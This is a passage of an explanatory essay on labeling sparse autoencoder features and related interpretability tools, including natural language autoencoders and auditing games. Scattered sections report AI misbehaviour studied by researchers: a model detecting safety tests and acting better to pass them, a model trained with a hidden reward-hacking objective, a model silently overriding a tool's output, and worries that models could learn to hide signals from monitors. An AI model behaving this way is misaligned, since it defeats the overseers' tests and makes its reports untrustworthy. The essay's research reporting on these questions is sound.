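| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means (average activation with the concept minus average without it) | 0.239 | 0.942 |
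| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

SAEs did badly at both detection and steering when the researchers relied on labels. Linear probes did very well at detection but even worse than SAE features at steering, so they don't always beat SAEs. Difference in means, a much simpler method, did better than SAE features at both tasks.

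The two SAE rows matter most for labeling. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from machine-written labels on Neuronpedia and tested each SAE feature on the concept its label named, so a wrong label was enough to make a feature fail. When they ignored the labels and used 144 examples per concept to choose a feature from the same dictionary, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary often had a feature that could detect the concept, but the label was on a different one. Wu and colleagues accept that bad labels at least partly explain their poor SAE results.

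This finding supports both sides. It suggests that better labels would make existing dictionaries much more useful. But the better features were found with the same examples used to train the linear probes, and the probes still scored higher. The features' score of 0.917 is also unimpressive, because a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. Choosing features by detection performance didn't improve steering.

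Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) report in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that some features mainly respond to certain words in the input and others mainly push the model toward certain words in its output, but few do both strongly. One feature in Gemma 2 is active on the word "primary". Raising it moderately has no useful effect, and raising it a lot makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer isn't active on words about hair but makes the model write fluently about a girl's messy hair. A label based on the texts that activate the hair feature could miss its effect on the output.

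Arad and colleagues measured each feature's effect on the output with one run of the model and discarded those with little effect. On AxBench's layer 20 task for Gemma 2 9B, the average SAE score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 with the strictest filter, close to LoRA's 0.602. The comparison favors the SAE because each concept in the benchmark belongs to one feature, so discarding a feature also removes its concept from the SAE's average, while LoRA's average covers all 500 concepts. Still, the result shows that some features steer well and that researchers can identify them with little compute. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that choosing features with a different measure also markedly improved steering scores on three models. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), combining features with similar directions also improved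 steering, as one would expect if a dictionary spreads a concept over several entries.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) responded to AxBench more directly, by replacing the labels. The new labels came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their own posts, for example with "baseball" or "alcohol". Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that are active throughout posts with a given tag and rarely elsewhere, and labeled each feature with its tag. They used posts from 11 forums and kept at most the 50 best matches from each.

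With these labels, features from several forums steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with the existing Neuronpedia labels, and these scored about as poorly as they had for Wu and colleagues. Removing the step that checks a feature's effect on the output made the results only slightly worse. In this case, a label based on input did predict what the feature would make the model write.

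The reply is only a partial rebuttal, as it acknowledges. Prompting still worked better, and the same method didn't steer a Llama model well. The reply's tags are also simpler than many Neuronpedia labels, and prompting scored higher on them too. The experiments used the features with the best matches. Even if all 550 labels matched different features, they would cover less than half a percent of a dictionary with 131,000 features. Successful steering can also produce odd answers. With the alcohol feature raised, the model correctly explained how to say "good evening" in French, then advised the user to drink responsibly. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of controlled damage and see its main value in research, where it can confirm that a label is right.

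### What the DeepMind team claimed

Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs are unlikely to be a "gamechanger" any time soon and plausibly never will be. They based this mainly on the overall record, arguing that if SAEs were a big step forward, researchers shouldn't have such trouble finding convincing cases where SAEs beat simpler methods.

They expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring strange behavior in models and for finding flaws in datasets. They explicitly did not claim that SAEs are useless, that nobody should work on them, or that probes would win on every out-of-distribution task, and they did not commit to giving up SAEs themselves. They wanted future SAE research to focus on understanding and fixing the method's limitations rather than on further improving reconstruction. They praised a new training method that reduced feature absorption, in which a general feature fails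 to activate where a more specific one has taken over its role.

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that vague, approximate interpretability can already be useful, but agreed that people who had hoped for enumerative safety had good reason to be disappointed.

In December 2025 the team released Gemma Scope 2, with SAEs for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models. But Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental SAE research is no longer a priority, and says the team hopes others will find the dictionaries useful. McDougall and colleagues explain in the technical paper that they were responding to a surge of work that uses SAEs to study how models carry out complex behavior.

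### "Pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability

The same month, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended the team's argument from SAEs to interpretability in general. The team is moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now starts with a problem that matters for safety, picks a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. The team regrets measuring SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity in 2024, because nobody knew what a given improvement in those numbers was worth.

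The main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's safety tests before release, the model's rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better than that direction despite years of work on them. The Google DeepMind team concludes that SAEs are a powerful tool for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that a researcher who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it.

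Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led the company's 2024 work on scaling SAEs, made the case for continuing the larger project in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a little information and the overall picture can be wrong. Gao argues that a real understanding of the mechanism would make it easier to tell whether a model is scheming when its behavior fits several explanations. That understanding would also be more likely to carry over to future AI systems, or at least to give people warning before a safety method stops working.

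Gao's position is a weaker defense of SAEs than it may seem. The progress Gao describes in most detail comes from training new language models with very few connections, so that researchers can follow a behavior through about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. Gao also proposes a stricter simulation test for labels, in which researchers would replace the model's real activations with the simulated ones and check whether the model still works as well. Gao says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests the field can devise.

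Readers of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* disagreed about whether full understanding is a sensible goal. One argued that a capable model reflects more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind, and that a more modest goal would just be pragmatic interpretability. Another expected simple detectors to stop working if developers rely on them too much, because training could teach a model to hide the signal.

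*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who have to beat simple methods on a task will end up keeping whatever improves the score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. This is a real drawback of the DeepMind approach. But researchers who reject such tests need another way to find out that they are wrong, and reconstruction error had not provided one.

The two camps disagree less about SAEs than about the future of the field. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead". Gao thinks it is very much alive, but Gao's case for it doesn't depend on a complete, labeled dictionary.

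### What follows for labels

The only advice about labels in the March 2025 announcement is technical: researchers who report an average label score should also weight it by how often each feature is active. Any other conclusions about labeling have to be drawn from the experiments.

When someone can already name a concept, they can train a detector for it from examples and have little reason to look up a feature's label. Wu and colleagues spent less than $0.00006 on a language model for each training example, so the 144 examples for one concept cost under a cent. Even after adding the cost of a researcher's time and of running the model, each lookup saves little, so a shared dictionary needs a great many lookups to repay its cost. The feature that the researcher finds will probably also be a worse detector than the trained one, and labeling can't improve the feature itself.

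Labels are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. The DeepMind team wasn't looking for question marks when it compared its two sets of prompts, and a person had to recognize what the feature responded to before anyone could fix the data. A wrong label could have hidden the problem. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a feature separated texts about Italy from others with an AUROC of 0.989, but its machine-written label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone skimming the labels would have passed over it.

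The DeepMind team also treats labels as limited evidence. If a feature's dashboard suggests that it represents awareness of being tested, the team considers that weaker support than an experiment in which a direction built from prompts about testing changes the model's behavior. On this view, a label is a guess about where to look, which the researcher still has to test. Only the few dozen features that stand out in a particular comparison need good labels for that purpose, and researchers don't know which features those are until they make the comparison.

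## The case for labeling only what an investigation needs

A question about one piece of a model's behavior usually involves few features. If a dictionary has 1 million features and 50 are active per token, a 20-token prompt can activate at most 1,000 different ones, or 0.1% of the dictionary, and many of those have little effect on the model's output. A researcher can therefore label only the features that seem to matter for the question, then test each label with an experiment on the model.

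This approach treats an SAE somewhat like a clustering algorithm, which sorts data into groups without being told which groups to look for. A shop that clusters its customers can get an idea worth checking from one of the groups, even though another run might draw the boundaries differently. The shop doesn't expect the groups to be the only correct way to divide its customers.

### Samuel Marks and the DeepMind team

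The comparison with clustering comes from the comments under the March 2025 announcement by Smith and colleagues. Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, had pasted a conversation from X with Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, and Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the announcement. A commenter, apparently another member of the DeepMind team, replied that SAEs were a neat way to make partial sense of activations, but belonged with clustering rather than with methods that could find a model's "true representational directions". Marks agreed and mentioned having already treated SAEs this way.

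The same reply, under the post by Smith and colleagues, says that such a tool can give researchers a quick first look at a model or dataset, but that it leaves strange gaps and draws boundaries that people have to correct by hand. The reply doesn't settle whether SAEs are the best source of hypotheses, since some alternatives need only the model's outputs and don't require training a dictionary.

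Marks doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than a vague, approximate kind. Marks argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should already be useful. This is plausible for debugging, where a researcher can test a half-right idea and correct it, but it doesn't apply to enumerative safety.

Marks and the DeepMind team disagreed more about what the experiment on harmful prompts had shown. Marks shared the team's doubt that even a perfect SAE would do much better than ordinary probes, but thought the experiment mainly tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts. Marks proposed a different test, in which a person decides which features the classifier may use, based on what they mean. Labels would then be part of the method, whereas in the DeepMind experiment an algorithm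 chose the features and nobody had to understand them.

Nanda replied that the large gap between SAEs and linear probes still counted against SAEs, because it suggested that SAEs had not found the right concepts. Conmy thought SAEs were still producing too little for the effort the field had put into them.

Both sides thought SAEs could be useful for generating hypotheses, but Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems. Marks attributed most of the rest to overseeing how a model reaches its answers when nobody has data that isolates that reasoning. For example, one model might output what it computes to be true, while another outputs what it predicts the user believes. If their answers agree on every example researchers can check, a probe trained on those examples can't distinguish the two models.

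### Removing a known cue

Marks, Rager and colleagues had tried a simple case of this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Their method, SHIFT, removes a misleading cue from a classifier once someone has recognized it. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies. The classifier was supposed to identify a person's profession, but gender and profession were correlated in its training data, so it could get the right answers by relying on gender.

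SHIFT assumes that researchers have no balanced data, which they could use to train a new classifier, and no examples labeled by gender. They find the SAE features that affect the existing classifier's output, and a person reads what each one responds to and picks out those that concern gender. Setting those features to zero makes the classifier rely less on gender. The person's understanding of a few features replaces the missing data, and nobody has to label the rest of the dictionary.

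*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task is too simple to validate SHIFT, because features that detect particular words would be enough. As an alternative, it reports deleting gender-related words from the biased data and training a classifier on the remaining text. In one run, this classifier got 92.7% of unbiased biographies right, compared with 89% for one trained on unbiased data.

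In *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*, Marks accepts that a simpler method can match SHIFT here with the same information. The result made Marks less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder problem, but Marks still thinks the argument for it is sound. Another reader doubted that the problem would arise in practice, since people willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could collect better data instead. The strongest reply would be a case where that data can't be obtained and the cue isn't tied to particular words, and Bias in Bios isn't such a case.

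The labeling step may not need a person either. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality by having a language model choose which features to remove.

### Labels written for one prompt

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features contribute to a model's output on a single prompt. Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025, using features from a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. The researchers estimate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output, then remove the parts of the graph that have little influence. They read example texts for the remaining features and, mostly by hand, write a short label for each and group features with similar roles.

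One graph concerned a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Anthropic's researchers found that features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the end of this line, before the model began the next one. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. This experiment supports the label more strongly than texts about rabbits could, because it tests the role the researchers think the feature plays in this prompt.

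Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used an attribution graph to investigate a worrying behavior in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes ignored the output of its own tools. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, so it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. This earlier answer influenced the model's reply more than the "ends in 92" feature that was active on the tool's output.

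How detailed a label needed to be depended on the question. The label "numbers" would have fit both sets of features, but it would have hidden the competition between 91 and 92. Someone labeling the whole dictionary in advance can't know which distinctions a later investigation will need.

Grouping features by hand also makes dictionary size matter less. If a larger dictionary splits one feature into three, a researcher can put the three back together. According to the reply that compared SAEs to clustering, one strength of attribution graphs is that they allow this kind of manual adjustment. But the explanation then depends on a person's judgment about which features belong together, and the researcher has to redo the grouping for each new prompt. Anthropic's researchers also reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

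### The auditing game

Anthropic tested a broader kind of investigation in its auditing game, also in March 2025. The researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. To win, a team had to identify the single objective behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. The model had learned about a fictional set of errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and its objective was to exploit those errors for a higher score.

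Three of the four teams succeeded, using SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behavior from the model, and searches of its training data. The fourth had no access to the model's internals or training data. A few suspicious features were enough to suggest where to look, so the successful teams didn't need a complete list.

This is weaker evidence for SAEs than it seems, for two reasons. First, the researchers later found that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was also a good way to discover the objective in the training data. Marks concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than expected. Second, the training data explicitly discussed AI systems with this objective, which Marks says was plausibly important for all the auditing techniques. A real model could develop a bad objective that no document in its training data describes.

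Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) confirms that the earlier interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace the behavior to training data. When Anthropic repeated the game without giving the auditor that data, the auditor using those tools won less than 3% of the time. The features could lead someone to a revealing document, but they rarely exposed the motive by themselves.

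### Describing an activation in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which doesn't use a dictionary, improved on this result. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Marks helped develop the NLA at Anthropic.

If $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor, training tries to minimize the average of

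$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - R(V(\mathbf{x})) \rVert^2$$

over many activations $\mathbf{x}$. This is the same reconstruction error as in an SAE. The difference is that the information has to pass through words rather than through a short list of active features.

Both models begin as copies of the language model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. Training directly from these copies works poorly because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first collected activations from the last token of many text snippets and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each snippet. They trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this initial training, the reconstructions typically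 explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

The main training is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation and is rewarded for how accurately the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from them. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty helps keep the text readable. The finished NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance.

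The loss doesn't reward true descriptions, just as an SAE's loss doesn't reward features that people can name. The two models could in principle develop a code in which odd word choices carry information that a reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the text.

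### What NLAs found in audits

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The clearest success involved early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model used it, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The same pattern appeared in four other conversations, each with a different language.

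The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The explanation then no longer depended on the NLA's accuracy, because anyone with access could read the faulty data.

They had no such check when they used NLAs to measure whether Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response, had the NLA describe the activations, and counted the response if any description referred to a test. In a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, they counted 16% of responses, although the model never mentioned a test in its output. They counted 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

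The difference between tests and ordinary use is encouraging, and more realistic test prompts lowered the rate, as expected. But the verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might recognize a famous benchmark from information in the activation even if the model under study had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe the model's true beliefs.

An intervention gives better evidence that some descriptions capture information the model uses. In a toy task, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two reconstructed activations to the model made it give odd numbers more often than adding a random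 direction did. For the carrot couplet, a similar edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the rhyme about half the time.

The new version of the auditing game used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. An auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data found the motive only 12% to 15% of the time, though that was at least four times the rate without an NLA. Anthropic had trained both the NLA and the SAEs on generic data, so neither had learned from the documents that implanted the motive.

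NLAs also take a lot of compute. They generate hundreds of tokens for each activation, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run them on every token of a long conversation. Researchers have to choose which activations to examine, much as they do with SAE features.

Many of the details in the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions are wrong. In a test on ordinary text, about 64% of its claims about general themes were true, compared with 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% of its claims about other details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims that recur across several neighboring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and try to confirm them with another method.

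### Reading a label from a direction

NLAs can also label some SAE features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) report that Neuronpedia gave a verbalizer a feature's direction in place of an activation. For some features of Gemma 3 27B, the verbalizer wrote a passable label without further training, and this label sometimes agreed with the one another language model had written from example texts. Lin and Chanin say they have no idea why this sometimes works, and call their experiment very unscientific.

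An SAE direction is only one part of an activation, so it isn't the kind of input the verbalizer was trained on. This may be why the NLA's own check failed. When Lin and Chanin gave existing feature labels to the reconstructor and compared its output with the SAE direction, the similarity was almost always very low. Comparing the wording of the existing label with the verbalizer's description worked better, but the two can agree and both be wrong.

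In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to label SAE features. They add a feature's direction to the model's activations while it processes a fixed prompt asking for an explanation, and train the later layers to produce the feature's label. The prompt contains no example texts, so the trained model can label a new feature from its direction alone, without anyone first running a large text collection through the SAE.

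The best version used Gemma 3 27B and 48,000 features from a dictionary of 262,000, with labels from Neuronpedia. Because those labels vary in quality, Meng and colleagues used a language model to filter out the bad ones. They then tested the system on unseen features from the same dictionary and from a separately trained dictionary of 65,000 features for the same layer. Another language model judged whether each new label agreed with Neuronpedia's.

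| Test features | Agreement, dictionary used in training | Agreement, new dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 sampled features that passed the basic filter | 52.3% | 64.4% |
| 1,000 sampled features that passed a stricter filter | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| 200 low-numbered features that passed the stricter filter | 80.5% | 56.5% |

Before training, the same language model agreed with Neuronpedia on at most 2.5% of the features, so it learned something in training that carries over to another dictionary. The two dictionaries have different features, and those in the smaller one may be easier to describe, so the higher scores in two rows don't show that the model labels the new dictionary better. The test also changed the dictionary size, so it doesn't show what happens when only the seed changes.

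Agreement with Neuronpedia's labels is an imperfect measure of accuracy. For a feature that is consistently most active on the word "forever", Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while Meng and colleagues' system produced "forever", which fits the examples better. But the system was trained on Neuronpedia's labels, so it may also reproduce their typical mistakes. Because the filter kept features without a good label out of the tests, the scores probably overstate how well the system would do on a whole dictionary. Meng and colleagues also ran each version only once. The system did much worse in later layers. With 12,000 training labels, agreement at layer 53 of the same model was between 20% and 46%.

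Meng and colleagues also used the 27B system to label features from smaller Gemma models, after training a simple linear map between the models' activations. Compared with a system trained on the smaller model's own labels, this worked slightly better for the 1B model but worse for the 4B model.

### When the description depends on its training

An NLA has no list of features that could split or merge, so in that sense it doesn't depend on a dictionary. But its descriptions depend on another training run, including the summaries used for the warm start. To measure how much those summaries matter, independent researchers in 2026 used Anthropic's public code to train several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, changing only the instructions for the summaries.

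In the first test, Claude ended every summary with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps, presumably because words that never change give the reconstructor no information about the activation. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, that theme almost entirely disappeared too.

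Then they asked Claude to make false statements loosely related to each text. A language model later judged how many of the NLA's claims were true of the text, giving partial credit for claims that were partly right.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Explained variance after all training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
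| True claims after all training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end, the two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, but one's descriptions contained about ten times as many true claims as the other's. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA's descriptions less truthful while improving its reconstruction. A user therefore can't judge from an NLA's reconstruction score whether to believe its descriptions, just as a researcher can't judge from an SAE's score which dictionary is right.

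One possible reason is that even a little correct information helps reconstruction a lot. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token matters most for reconstruction. The false claims may also vary with the subject in a consistent way that the reconstructor can learn. Anthropic's paraphrasing test wouldn't rule that out, since rewording a false claim doesn't change its meaning.

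The experiment used one fairly old model with 7 billion parameters and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard setup. The NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims, even though it explained only about 61% of the variance. In Anthropic's larger models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so the drop from 21% to 7.6% may not occur at that scale. Both sets of tests check claims about the text. A false claim about the text is a reason to distrust a claim about the model's reasoning, but doesn't prove that claim false.

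SAEVerbalizer still depends on a dictionary, because someone has to give it a direction from one. But if a new dictionary replaces the old one, researchers can generate labels for the features they need without repeating the whole procedure. Those labels can't show which dictionary divides the model's activity more usefully, and a fluent label may make an arbitrary division look meaningful.

On-demand descriptions therefore move much of the uncertainty from the dictionary to the model that writes the description, which can make mistakes harder to notice. A person can check an ordinary label against the texts that activate the feature, but an NLA's claim about a model's reasoning doesn't come with a list of examples to check.

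Researchers can still test a claim by changing the prompt, intervening on the model or searching its training data, as Anthropic did with the answers in Russian. If the test supports the claim, it matters little whether another dictionary or NLA would have led to the same idea. A missed problem is harder to deal with, because if a dictionary has no clear feature for it and it never appears in the NLA's output, the researcher has nothing to test and may wrongly conclude that the model is fine.

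## Do labels survive a change of dictionary size?

Researchers who want more detail, or a more complete list of features, usually train a larger dictionary for the same language model. Whether an old label still applies depends on what has happened to its feature. Some features reappear almost unchanged, while others split into narrower features or stop activating on some of the inputs their labels describe. The larger dictionary also contains features with no counterpart in the smaller one, so nobody has labeled them yet.

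### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in 2023, after training dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on the same small model. One of their examples is base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one base64 feature, which seemed to activate on every token of a base64 string. The middle one had three, and the largest had many more.

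The three features looked like duplicates at first, because all were active on base64 and predicted plausible base64 to follow. But one responded more to letters and another to digits. The digit feature rarely predicted more digits. The researchers traced this to the tokenizer, which joins neighboring digits into one token, so a second token of digits can't come next. The third feature responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The label "base64" from the smallest dictionary would be true of all three features but wouldn't distinguish them.

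Bricken and colleagues suggested that a small dictionary shows the true features at a coarser resolution. This idea depends on their guess that the true features form tight clusters of similar directions, and that a small dictionary has room for only about one feature per cluster. If so, the small dictionary's labels may be vague compared with a larger dictionary's, but they are not false. The training loss gives reasons to doubt that labels always stay true when the dictionary size changes.

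### Why the loss favors narrow features

Suppose that a model represents each punctuation mark as the sum of two directions, one for punctuation in general and one for the particular mark. All the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. There are three equally common marks (comma, period and question mark), and each active feature costs λ, as with the L0 penalty. A dictionary could handle them in three ways:

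| Features for punctuation | Active per mark | Squared error | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One, pointing toward the average of the three marks | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 + λ |
| Four: "punctuation" and one for each mark | 2 | 0 | 2λ |
| Three: one for each mark, with the punctuation direction built in | 1 | 0 | λ |

The last option has the lowest loss for any λ above zero, and it uses one fewer entry than the second. Training therefore tends to replace the general feature with three narrow ones once the dictionary has room, even if the language model still uses the general concept. An L1 penalty also favors merging. Directions must have length 1, so a merged feature has an activation of √2 (about 1.4), while the activations of two separate features add up to 2.

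The first row resembles a finding from a real model. Bussmann and Leask wrote *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, and one of them reports in the comments that a 768-feature dictionary for GPT-2 had a single feature for weekdays. A 49,152-feature dictionary had features for individual days, and the weekday feature from the smaller dictionary was close to their average.

Absorption also happens because it reduces the number of active features, but the general feature remains and stays off for some of the words it should cover. Thousands of words begin with S, so a dictionary can't give each one its own feature and has to keep a general "begins with S" feature. If a common word such as "short" does get its own feature, that feature can include the S direction, and the general one can stay off. The dictionary then reconstructs "short" just as well with one active feature instead of two.

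Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed this in *A is for Absorption*, using artificial data whose true features they had chosen. One feature was present in 25% of the samples and another in 5%. When the two occurred independently, the SAE recovered both perfectly. When the rarer feature occurred only together with the common one, the SAE learned to switch the common one off whenever the rarer one was present. Keeping the two apart requires an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active features per sample, while absorption requires 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The SAE had as many entries as there were true features, so a shortage of entries wasn't the reason.

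A heavy penalty can also favor a general feature over specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider *k* related concepts that are all present at once, such as several kinds of fruit. Each concept is the sum of a shared direction of length 1 and a part of its own with squared length α². Separate features cost kλ and leave no error. A single feature for the shared direction costs λ and leaves an error of kα², so it has the lower loss when

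$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With three fruits and α² = 0.4, the threshold is 0.6. Zhang and colleagues also call this outcome absorption, although here the general feature replaces the specific ones. Two dictionaries of the same size can therefore need labels at different levels of detail because researchers trained them with different penalties.

### The word that "starts with S" missed

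Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using the first letter of a word, because the correct answer is undisputed. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, then looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe.

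One or two features per letter usually stood out. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 3, feature 6510 looked like a detector for words beginning with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean it was active on every S word and no others. But it was not active on "short", the only miss in a sample list of S words, even though the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly.

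A different feature, 1085, was active on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main feature usually was on other words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

The researchers then checked whether the model used this direction. Setting feature 1085 to zero damaged the model's answer far more than removing any other feature. After they removed the S direction from feature 1085, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. The feature's obvious label, "short", accurately describes when it activates but leaves out the information that mattered for this task.

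Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and a smaller number they trained for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Their count is probably too low, because they included a case only if the main features were completely inactive and a single other feature had clearly taken their place.

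The label "starts with S" would look right to anyone reading the feature's dashboard, because nearly all the example texts would fit it. The dashboard doesn't list the words that should have activated the feature but didn't. Automated scoring has much the same weakness. If a feature for women's names doesn't activate on "Lily", a test with 20 random passages where the feature is inactive will rarely include that name.

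Longer labels can't solve this, because no rule based on meaning predicts the exceptions, which depend on which words happened to get their own features. A researcher can find the exceptions by comparing the feature with a probe, or by typing in test sentences if they think to try "short".

How much the gaps matter depends on how the feature is used. A researcher who wants a rough idea of what the model is doing with a word can tolerate a few misses. They matter more to someone who uses a feature labeled "deception" as an alarm, because it may not activate on a kind of deception that has its own narrow feature. Chanin and colleagues single out bias and deceptive behavior as areas where people need to know that a feature catches every case.

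### Stitching two dictionaries together

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a large enough dictionary would find the right list of features, even if dictionaries of every size have flaws like these. To be canonical, the features would have to be unique, complete and indivisible. The paper uses two techniques to test for completeness and indivisibility.

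Stitching means adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measuring how the reconstruction error changes. If an added feature reduces the error, it supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it increases the error, the smaller dictionary probably already represented that information and now counts it twice.

Leask and colleagues used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Testing every combination of features would have taken too much computing, so they sorted features by cosine similarity. They call a feature of the larger dictionary "novel" if

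$$\max_j\, \cos(\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{large}}, \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{small}}) < \theta,$$

where the maximum runs over all features of the smaller dictionary. Otherwise they call it a "reconstruction" feature, because it covers roughly the same ground as an existing one. They set θ at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after looking at the data.

In the comparison between 768 and 1,536 features, 657 of the larger dictionary's features, or 43%, were novel. Bussmann and Leask give an overall figure of about 35% in their earlier post. When added individually, 628 of the 657 reduced the error, and adding them all reduced it by almost 10%. The other 879 were reconstruction features, which are similar to features in the smaller dictionary. Of these, 598 increased the error and 281 reduced it, so a new feature can add something even if it is similar to an old one.

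One novel feature in the larger dictionary is active on the phrase "make sure". The closest features in the smaller dictionary concern words like "suggest", "surely" and "protect", with similarities of 0.30 to 0.35. When the "make sure" feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.589, compared with 0.293 for the larger one. The smaller dictionary was missing something about this phrase that better labels for its features wouldn't have supplied.

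Reconstruction features can't simply be added, so the researchers swapped them. They linked every pair of features from the two dictionaries whose similarity was above θ, then replaced the smaller dictionary's features in each linked group with the larger dictionary's features from the same group. They added the novel features first and then swapped the rest, which let them move step by step from 768 features to 12,288, with the error falling on average at each stage.

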